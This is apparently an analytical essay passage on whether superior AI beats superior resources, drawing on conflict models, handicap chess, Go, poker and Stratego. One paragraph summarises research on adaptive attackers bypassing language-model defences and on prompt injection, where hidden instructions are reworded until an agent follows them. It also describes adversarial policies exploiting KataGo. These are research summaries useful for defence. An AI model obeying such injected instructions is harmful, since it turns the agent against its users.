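The middle column applies when a firm's AI makes every machine and every dollar ten times as productive. The right-hand column applies when the AI helps only once, for example through a better overall plan. An AI that runs a firm's whole research effort is probably closer to the first case. When the exponent is above 1, that case gives a poorer competitor with better AI a higher chance of winning than the second does.

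Both versions assume that each contestant competes alone. One of Skaperdas's axioms is that third parties don't affect the relative chances of any two contestants. A leader that puts in ten times the effort of each of ten rivals wins half the time at r = 1 and 99.9 percent of the time at r = 4. But if the rivals pool their efforts and act as one, the leader's chance is 50 percent at any r. So followers have the strongest reason to form an alliance when r is high, which is also when a lead is most dangerous.

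These formulas look only at the ratio of efforts, so 100 against 200 is the same contest as 10 against 20. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed using the difference instead:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(k(E₂ − E₁)))

In the difference version with k = 0.04, the weaker side has a 40 percent chance of winning at 10 against 20 but only about 2 percent at 100 against 200. If this version is right, the stronger of two firms becomes steadily more likely to win as both grow, even if the ratio between them stays constant. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference version suits conflicts with places to hide, imperfect information and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

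The difference version also allows a competitor to spend nothing and still get part of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, but the second gets a 7 percent share. A small software company that keeps some loyal customers without trying to match the market leader is in much the same position.

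Nobody knows which version describes technological competition. Sung-Ha Hwang writes that there is no consensus on which version is more plausible even for conflicts in general. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) report in *Technologies of Conflict* that the ratio version fits seventeenth-century European battles, while a third version, based on the normal distribution, fits basketball results better than the other two. Researchers have made few such estimates, partly because they can rarely observe effort and have to use spending or troop numbers instead.

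Jia and Skaperdas also review estimates from a database of battles fought between 1600 and 1989. Better leadership raised the attacker's predicted chance of success by about 45 percentage points, and better military information raised it by 26. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, say from two to one to three to one, added only about 5. This seems to favour capability over resources, but the historians who scored leadership already knew who had won, which may have biased their scores. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias isn't severe, though I still expect it to be worst for something as hard to judge as leadership.

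### Lanchester's square law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester reached a much less favourable result for the smaller side during the First World War. Two forces shoot at each other, and each loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If A and B are the numbers and α and β the quality of each side's soldiers, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. A side outnumbered ten to one needs 100 times the quality to match its opponent. Numbers are squared because each additional soldier both adds firepower and gives the enemy another target to get through. In hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can face only one opponent at a time, ten times the quality is enough.

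Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's model as the extreme case of a contest success function, since the stronger force always wins. The model fits a research race poorly, because laboratories don't compete by eliminating each other's engineers. It may fit a battle between drone swarms much better.

Even in battle, the formula understates the value of good planning, because it assumes that all units on both sides are fighting from the start. Ten tanks that meet thirteen equally good tanks at once will lose, with about eight of the thirteen surviving. If the ten can catch the others in separate groups of eight and five, they destroy both groups and have about three tanks left, so their commander wins with no advantage in numbers or equipment. The square law measures the effect of superior quality in a straight fight, which a much smarter competitor would try hard to avoid.

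### Many cheap attempts

A weak method can succeed by trying often enough. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 3,000 tries give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. More generally, when the chance per try, p, is small, reaching 95 percent takes about 3/p tries. A competitor with less insight, whose chance per try is ten times lower, can therefore catch up by trying ten times as often.

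Jia and Skaperdas describe a reading of contest success functions in which each side makes a number of independent attempts and enters only its best one. If all attempts come from the same distribution, a side with one attempt against a rival's twenty wins one time in 21, the same result as the contest success formula at r = 1.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, applies this idea to code-breaking. It supposes that a team of human experts spends perhaps a million dollars on one promising new approach to factoring large numbers, while an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the AI gives equal value for money even if each of its tries is about three million times less likely to succeed than the team's. The paper gives no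 source for these costs, and the comparison depends entirely on the chance of success per try, which nobody has measured. But it is right that cheap checking changes which searches are worth attempting.

The formula fails in several common situations, the most important being when tries are correlated. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance per try on one problem in ten, and no chance on the other nine because it lacks a necessary idea. Its average chance per try is still 0.1 percent, but 3,000 tries will solve a randomly chosen problem only 10 percent of the time, and more tries won't help. Repeatedly asking the same model the same question is likely to run into this problem, because the model's blind spots stay the same.

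Detection also limits how much repeated attempts can achieve. If an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into a network on each try, and each failure carries a 1 percent chance of an alarm that ends the attack, its overall chance of getting in is only about 9 percent, however many times it tries. Cost is a simpler limit, since 3,000 laboratory experiments at $10,000 each cost $30 million.

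Finally, someone has to recognise which tries succeeded. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a test wrongly approves 1 percent of failures, 3,000 tries will produce about 30 false successes and three real ones. Sorting them is easy if a second test is cheap, but much harder if each candidate is a drug that needs a clinical trial. More capable systems may do better on all of these problems by varying their approaches, attracting less attention and designing better tests. An AI's capability can therefore matter a lot even in a search that looks like pure trial and error.

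### Steps that thinking doesn't speed up

If thinking takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect because the other parts still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When thinking is half the work, a tenfold gain in thinking speed makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and a hundredfold gain makes it 1.98 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would double the project's speed. When thinking is 90 percent of the work, the limit is a tenfold speedup.

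Suppose a project takes 50 weeks of thinking at human speed and ten five-week experiments, run one after another. A company that thinks 100 times as fast as people do finishes in 50.5 weeks, and a rival that thinks five times as fast finishes in 60. The first company thinks twenty times as fast as its rival but finishes less than ten weeks earlier. That lead is enough to win a patent, but one failed experiment can use up about half of it.

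If the rival gets a second laboratory, it can run two experiments at a time. It then finishes in 35 weeks and wins easily, as long as the experiments don't depend on one another's results. In this case, doubling the equipment saves more time than any possible gain in thinking speed.

But these calculations often wrongly treat the ten experiments as fixed. If the more capable company chooses its experiments so well that it needs only four, it finishes in 20.5 weeks and beats the rival with two laboratories. It also far exceeds the doubling that the formula seemed to allow, because it removed slow steps that the formula holds constant. Replacing a physical test with a simulation has the same effect, as does using an instrument that produces a result in a day instead of a week.

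How far intelligence can get around slow steps is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by field. Amodei expects it to get around more of them over time, while *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor*, a short essay without data, argues that physics, ecology and social dynamics usually limit the improvement. For a given project, one can at least ask which slow steps exist only because people don't know enough. Many preliminary experiments do, but a safety trial that the law requires to last a year does not, nor does the time concrete takes to set. In AI research, the slow step may be running experiments on scarce computers, and economists have tried to estimate how far computing power and research labour can replace each other there.

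### Problems with a ceiling

On some problems, better thinking stops helping beyond a certain point. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Most children can learn to play that well, and even the most intelligent machine could only draw against them. The Elo formula doesn't account for this limit, because it places no upper bound on ratings.

A ceiling on performance protects a weaker competitor only if that competitor is already close to it. The best chess programs draw a large share of their games with each other, but they still beat human champions, who are much further from perfect play. A smarter player can also choose positions in which a particular opponent tends to make mistakes. If the opponent never makes any, the smarter player has to compete in some other way. For example, a company whose product is already about as good as physics allows can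 still compete on price or make something that replaces the product.

Encryption sets a different kind of limit. A common 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Even if each guess takes little effort, no realistic number of guesses would give an attacker a meaningful chance of finding the key.

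A better method might break the codes in everyday use. Mathematicians have not found a fast way to break them, but they have not proved that none exists. Generous and colleagues list new number theory for code-breaking among the things a country might search for with AI. Large quantum computers would be able to break some widely used codes with methods already known. Still, an attacker usually has easier options, such as stealing the key, finding a mistake in the encryption program, tricking an employee into handing over a password, or reading the message on an unlocked phone, which even perfect encryption does little to prevent.

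Many planning problems also appear to be hard to compute, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities. If the work doubles with every city added, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. But a route 1 percent longer than the shortest is good enough for a delivery firm, and good methods find such routes for lists far too long to solve by brute force. The difficulty of finding the best answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a competitor can gain by finding better answers than its rival.

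In chaotic systems, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated in the 1960s that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend a forecast by less than a week. In the real atmosphere the gains are even smaller, because errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest.

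Barak and Edelman's comparison of strategy to weather forecasting implies similar limits on prediction in politics and organisations, and *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor* adds financial markets. Neither essay specifies how far ahead those limits lie, and people, unlike the weather, can make agreements that make their behaviour easier to predict. They can also reduce their need for prediction. A farmer with a greenhouse depends less on next month's weather, and an investor can hold assets that do well under different outcomes. Speed also helps, because a firm that can redesign its product in a week has to predict demand only a week ahead, while a rival that needs a year has to guess what demand will be a year ahead.

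## Handicap chess: how much skill makes up for missing pieces

Handicap chess is one of the few contests that measure skill directly against resources. The stronger player removes a piece before the game starts (called giving odds), and the game then follows the ordinary rules. The players' ratings from normal games show the gap in skill, and the traditional point values of the pieces show the gap in resources. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39. An experimenter can keep removing pieces until the weaker player wins half the games, but nobody could adjust the resources of two competing chip makers this way.

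### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal reported an experiment of this kind in the 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*. The post was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Titotal was rated about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, based on a rough conversion from online ratings. The opponent was Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549 and played at the strongest setting on the website Lichess. Without a handicap, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million.

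| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points | The amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | one loss in ten games |
| Two bishops | 6 | won about half |
| Rook | 5 | one draw and one win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | lost every game |

To win with an extra queen, the amateur only had to avoid gross mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. The amateur began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. After both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, the amateur had 27 points against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

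The rook result is stranger, because two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook by the traditional count but made an enormous difference. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the missing material. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs several handicap programs, now puts the values in the starting position at 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A resource that its owner can't use until late in the contest is worth less than its nominal value, and the same is presumably true of money that a firm needs three years to turn into a factory.

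An extra piece is also worth more to a better player. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is roughly an International Master (rated about 2400), 600 points when the weaker player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that an extra one hardly matters. By the Elo formula, the knight multiplies the master's odds of winning by about 300 and the child's by 1.3. The contest success functions discussed above don't account for this, since they treat a given ratio of resources as equally useful whoever holds it. If business resembles chess in this respect, a rich firm with poor AI gets less out of its money than those functions predict.

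The experiment had a serious flaw, however. Stockfish looks for the move that does best against perfect replies, but a side that is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever it plays. The program therefore has little basis for choosing a trap over a line that loses slowly, and it may make the trades its opponent wants. A strong human giving odds to a beginner would complicate the position and wait for a blunder. The blogger remarked that a grandmaster might do better than the program by choosing positions that an amateur finds difficult. So the results measure how well a program plays from behind when it wasn't designed to do so.

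### Programs built to play from behind

Volunteers have since built programs for this purpose from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. They first added a setting called contempt, which makes Leela judge positions as if its opponent were weaker, so it avoids dull lines that would be correct against an equal. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that in early 2024 the version that gave queen odds performed at only about 1800 on Lichess, where ratings run higher than FIDE's. In March of that year, the grandmaster David Navara won a match against the knight-odds version. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) connects that match with the new contempt feature.

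The next change was to retrain Leela's neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, describes the method in the discussion under Kaufman's post. A Leela network plays a piece down against another network that has learned from human games to move as people do, mistakes included. Because the two never swap sides, the new network learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other, and can look for moves that people tend to answer badly. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Without a strong network to start from, it would have taken millions.

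The third change was to the search. Leela picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The standard search focuses increasingly on the replies that turn out best for the opponent. A trap with one hidden refutation looks promising at first, but Leela rejects it once the search finds the refutation, even if hardly any human would have found that reply.

The remedy, which Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced, is to stop the imagined opponent from improving. Whenever it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the search proceeds normally for the first N visits to that position and then freezes the result. On every later visit, it picks reply a with probability

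n(a) / N

where n(a) is the number of the first N visits that went to that reply. Leela's own moves still get the full search. Suppose that ten visits are allowed, and seven go to a natural reply that loses and three to the refutation of a trap. However long the search continues, the opponent will fall for the trap 70 percent of the time. If falling for it loses the game and finding the refutation wins it, the trap is worth 0.7 of a point to Leela, which beats a quiet move worth 0.4. The standard search would eventually value the trap at close to zero.

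Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, standard search | Wins, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, searching longer eventually made Leela play worse, because it accounted for replies its opponent would never find. This strongly supports the objection to the Stockfish experiment. The amateur still won easily when Stockfish searched deeper, but a deeper search that assumes perfect replies was unlikely to help. Against people online, search-contempt added about 150 rating points.

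Mcgowan says that a very long search still leads Leela to refute its own tricks, and a later version spends part of its effort on ordinary search so that it doesn't blunder while setting them. But Leela's overall gain is large, and it came from modelling its opponents' particular errors rather than from extra pieces. Ordinary chess ratings barely measure the ability to model an opponent's errors. Similarly, two firms could have equally good engineers while only one understands where its competitor tends to go wrong.

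### Matches against strong players

Before Leela, the best-known handicap program was Komodo Dragon, which had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela's main results follow. The time is what the human had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Opponent | Missing piece | Time | Leela's score |
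|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | knight | rapid and blitz | 3 out of 10 |
| 2024 | Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 out of 18 |
| Winter 2024–25 | Liang | knight | rapid and blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 out of 8 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 out of 9 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 |
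| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 out of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 |

Most of these figures come from people who run or train the programs and want the programs to look good. But Lichess keeps the games, and newspapers reported some of the matches independently. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) gives the same 14–2 score for Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world.

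Nakamura planned to play only three games at knight odds. He won the first and lost the next two, then decided to continue until he won again, but never did. His score of 12.5 percent was still better than the 4 percent that players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). In fast chess, Leela's skill therefore gives it a decisive advantage over the best humans even when they start with an extra knight.

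At rook odds, Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to matter more. Leela had moved to a faster graphics card between the two matches, but Kaufman thinks this helped only modestly. He attributes part of Leela's general success to avoiding even trades, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The amateur did the opposite against Stockfish and sought even trades. Both sides want to control how many pieces remain because skill can achieve more when there are more pieces.

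The strictest test was in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Seventeen players rated from 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. The players could win prize money for wins and draws, to keep them serious, and there were measures to rule out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a performance rating of 2321. With only 31 games, luck alone could easily shift that rating by 100 points either way. Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which handled up to twelve games at once. Leela had an edge but not a decisive advantage, since the humans won about one game in six.

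A full-strength Leela is rated above 3600, so playing without a rook in Jerusalem lowered its performance by nearly 1,300 rating points. In a game without a handicap, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1,300 points lower about one chance in 1,800. The comparison is rough, because programs are rated mainly on games against other programs, but it gives some idea of how much skill a single rook can offset.

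An extra rook is enough to win only if the player is careful. Lichess grades the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's, and every human winner in Jerusalem scored at least 97 percent. Some players scored 90 to 92 percent and lost. Leela usually reduced the advantage gradually until one serious error made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it. As Graham Laight points out in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), a program that starts this far behind can't win or even draw unless its opponent makes mistakes. It needs more of them when the handicap is larger.

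In the challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with an online blitz rating above 2500 who could win a majority of the points in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 or so games, played at three minutes each with no added time, so he allowed an extra second per move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 further games before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Xiong's win doesn't prove that he is the stronger player under these conditions, because an evenly matched player would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five, ignoring draws.

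Kaufman opened another challenge on 21 March 2026, with both of Leela's knights missing and no added seconds. He expected that it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength to win. International Master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten that version convincingly in slightly slower test games.

Large enough handicaps do defeat the program. Someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life describes beating Leela, after about nine tries, when it was missing both bishops and both knights. He kept trading pieces until Leela had little more than a king and one rook, and so few possible moves that he could check whether each one threatened him. The original conclusion that some shortages of resources are too large for any amount of skill to overcome therefore still holds, but the estimate of how large they must be was far too low. By the end of 2025, breaking even at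 queen odds in blitz took close to the strength of an International Master, whereas an amateur rated about 1100 had earlier won nine games in ten against Stockfish.

### How much thinking time is worth

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that the fast games in the 2026 challenge prove nothing, because people make blind errors in them, and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that undetected cheating is more likely in long games. He conceded that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

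Two knight-odds matches against Leela in January 2025 illustrate the difference between slow games and blitz. Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move and won 4.5–3.5. The next day, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela 8.5–0.5 at blitz. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress, Vietnam) reports that Benjamin won his first two games by reaching closed positions with locked pawns, an old weakness of chess programs. He then drew five of the remaining six and lost one. Kaufman writes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that he raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move after the third game. Leela had the better score from then on, though he admits this could be a coincidence.

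By a rough estimate, humans playing Leela at rook odds gained about 125 rating points each time their thinking time doubled. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the Jerusalem games, a difference of nearly 600 points. It moved quickly in both, so almost all the extra time went to the humans. In a 40-move game, the blitz time control of three minutes plus two seconds a move gave them a little over four minutes, while the Jerusalem control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move gave them 110 minutes, about 25 times as long.

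The two groups of players differed, however. The blitz figure comes from 59 online games against members of the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714. The players in Jerusalem averaged 2166, and twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings do, which would make Leela's classical performance look worse than it was and the effect of time look larger. Against the titled players in Jerusalem alone, Leela performed at 2417. That reduces the gap to about 490 points, close to the roughly 500 that Leela Chess Zero gives as the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical play.

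Even the lower figure means that extra time can make up for much of a gap in skill, and that timed contests between people and AI overstate the AI's advantage in work that people can do slowly. But only the humans had extra time in these games. With search-contempt, Leela's results improved steadily up to 20,000 positions per move, so it would probably also gain from more time. How much is unclear, because Mcgowan warns that with enough search Leela stops choosing its best tricks.

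### Practice, and who chooses to play

Lichess offers far more games than any organised match. Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* uses Lichess games with handicaps ranging from two knights to a queen and both rooks, sorted by the human's rating and the time limit. Its graphs are useful for seeing how results change with each handicap, but they probably make Leela look too strong, because people who start to win tend to leave or move to a smaller handicap, while those who lose keep trying.

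Suppose half the players in a rating group win 50 percent of their games, the other half win 10 percent, and everyone stops after one win. The first half play two games each on average, and the second half play ten. Together they win two of every twelve games, or 17 percent, although the average player's chance of winning a game is 30 percent. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual, and they may resign early because a rematch is always available. In one graph, a single user with more than a thousand games produces a visible spike. Gillen guesses that ratings estimated from the data are too high by a couple of hundred points. These problems are smaller in prize events, since players have a reason to take every game seriously and can't leave when they are ahead.

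Part of Leela's advantage fades as its opponents get used to it. Xiong lost on his first day and said his experience of very fast games at queen odds had helped him. Another player, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, needed some 70 games at queen odds before his score rose above half. Leela doesn't currently adapt to individual opponents, because its training used a model of human play in general. Gillen suggests it could use a player's past games to predict that person's mistakes. Practice doesn't help everyone equally, though. The International Master Mario Villanueva played 177 games at knight odds, most of them blitz, winning two and losing 169.

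A weaker player can also settle for a draw. Pablo Restrepo, a chess enthusiast with a Lichess rating of about 2080, played fourteen blitz games against Leela at rook odds and drew five. In the draws he posted, he locked the pawns and moved a single piece back and forth, usually his king, until the game ended. Leela often allows early repetitions when it is behind, because it plays as if its opponent were good enough to win half the points. A small firm that needs only to keep its existing customers is in a similar position, and is harder to beat than one that has to take over the market.

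In Go, the weaker player's handicap is extra stones placed on the board before the game. By informal estimates, the program KataGo, running on a home computer, can give the best professionals three or four stones and still compete with them. Its training for handicap games was less specialised than Leela's. In some practice games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides had this information. The same network played both sides, so the weaker side soon learned to avoid any particular trick, and only general methods of exploiting an advantage kept working. Such methods should hold up better against a rival that learns, though Leela's approach probably wins more against one that doesn't.

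### What carries over from the board

Chess has fixed rules, so a program that is missing its queen can't invent a new piece. In technological competition, the more capable side would try to invent the equivalent of one, which improves its chances against a richer rival. The less capable side also gains options, such as lobbying for favorable regulation.

Both players also see the whole board, so Leela can't hide its traps, and it might do better if it could. As titotal points out, secrets and betrayal in the real world favour the more intelligent side. But hidden information also adds an element of luck, which helps the weaker side in any single contest.

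Chess players take turns, which removes most of the benefit of speed. Leela often chose its move in a second or two, then waited, sometimes for several minutes, while its opponent thought. In a contest without turns, it could have made dozens of moves in the meantime. In Jerusalem, it could only use the spare time to play other people.

In chess, neither player can bring in resources from outside the game. Leela can recover lost material only by capturing pieces or promoting pawns, while a poor company with a good product can earn money, borrow it or attract investors. The richer company can also buy more, and chess has no equivalent of a rival that doubles its budget halfway through. The nearest equivalent may be strategy computer games, which often give the computer's side large extra resources at the hardest settings. A reader commenting on titotal's post observed that experienced people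 still beat it reliably.

Leela also practiced extensively against realistic copies of its opponents, which was possible only because people have recorded so many of their games. There is no comparable record of how a rival firm makes decisions, and a company that misjudges its competitor can't start over and try another 100,000 times.

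## Contests with chance, hidden information or blind spots

Leela learned to beat grandmasters by practising against a model of their mistakes. A weak player can use the same method to beat a superhuman program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs.

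### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was that it could run KataGo's neural network on any position, while KataGo never learned from its losses. This access, which anyone who can run a copy of a system has, did not include seeing the network's internal weights. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

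In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Searching longer helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

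Elo ratings can't describe this result. A 97 percent score implies that the attacker is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, yet amateurs who would lose badly to KataGo can beat the attacker.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness, so a long record of victories is poor evidence that a system has no blind spots.

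KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against a strong setting of the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against freshly trained attackers:

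| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers that won 91 and 81 percent of their games needed about 5 or 6 percent as much computing power as the programs they beat. Each defence worked well against attacks already encountered. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks to practise against took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply, so a much larger defensive effort might eventually succeed.

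General AI systems seem to share the weakness. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites tests of 12 recent defences for language models. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Its attacker keeps rewording the instructions until they get through. The most effective defences restricted which sources an agent could use for the inputs to its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

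These attacks make a model misbehave, which is different from outperforming it at its work. A blind spot is most dangerous when an opponent can choose what the system faces, as in computer security, trading or negotiation. It matters much less when two firms are racing to design a better battery, because no opponent is choosing design problems to confuse them. A firm can also notice a strange defeat and change its methods, which KataGo could not do between games.

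### Luck in poker

A poker player can make the right decision and still lose the hand, so a few hands are weak evidence of skill. In January 2017, the program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players of the time didn't normally use.

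That margin is huge by professional standards, but it amounts to only 0.147 big blinds per hand. Suppose a single hand typically swings the result by 15 big blinds (one standard deviation), which roughly fits the statistical significance that Brown and Sandholm reported. The swing is then about a hundred times the average gain. The chance that the better player is ahead grows slowly:

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
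|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 120,000 | 99.97% |

That chance reaches 95 percent after about 28,000 hands. Two years before Libratus, another Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, lost to professionals by 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, and its developers could still call the match a statistical tie.

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played professionals at six-player tables and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The standard error would have been larger without a statistical method that subtracts an estimate of each player's luck, such as being dealt good cards. Money had very little to do with the win, since training Pluribus cost less than $150 at cloud-computing prices.

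Luck also makes reserves more valuable. Libratus and its opponents started every hand with a fresh stack of chips, so a losing streak could not put anybody out of the game. If a player with Libratus's large edge had a fixed bankroll and faced an opponent with unlimited money, the player would eventually go broke about half the time starting with 500 big blinds, and about 7 percent of the time starting with 2,000. A company with superior AI but little cash faces the same problem if its success depends on a few large, uncertain projects, while a richer rival can survive more failures.

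### Hidden pieces

Hidden information and luck are separate difficulties. In hold'em, an opponent has one of only 1,326 possible pairs of cards. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, an opponent has one of more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Research teams had spent years and millions of dollars on Stratego without surpassing the best humans.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that did so with a few thousand dollars of training. It learned by playing against itself, and a second neural network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many plausible arrangements of those pieces from the second network, simulates its candidate moves against them and shifts towards the moves that do best on average.

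The program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew four and lost one, a score of 85 percent, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. The games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. A program built with the same methods won all four 50-game series against three of the top four players of Barrage, a shorter and more luck-dependent version of the game.

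Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness in Ataraxos is some evidence that it has none, but he played only 20 games and had no copy of the program to experiment on. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through far more human play.

In some games with hidden information, the best humans still beat AI fairly often. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in which players can't see most of the map. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, which means they won 26 and 36 percent of their games. The program has a clear edge, but nothing close to a decisive advantage in a single game.

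### Speed in StarCraft II

Generals.io and StarCraft II are played in real time, so fast players have an advantage that is mostly absent from chess and poker. In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies while seeing only the areas near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by 5–0.

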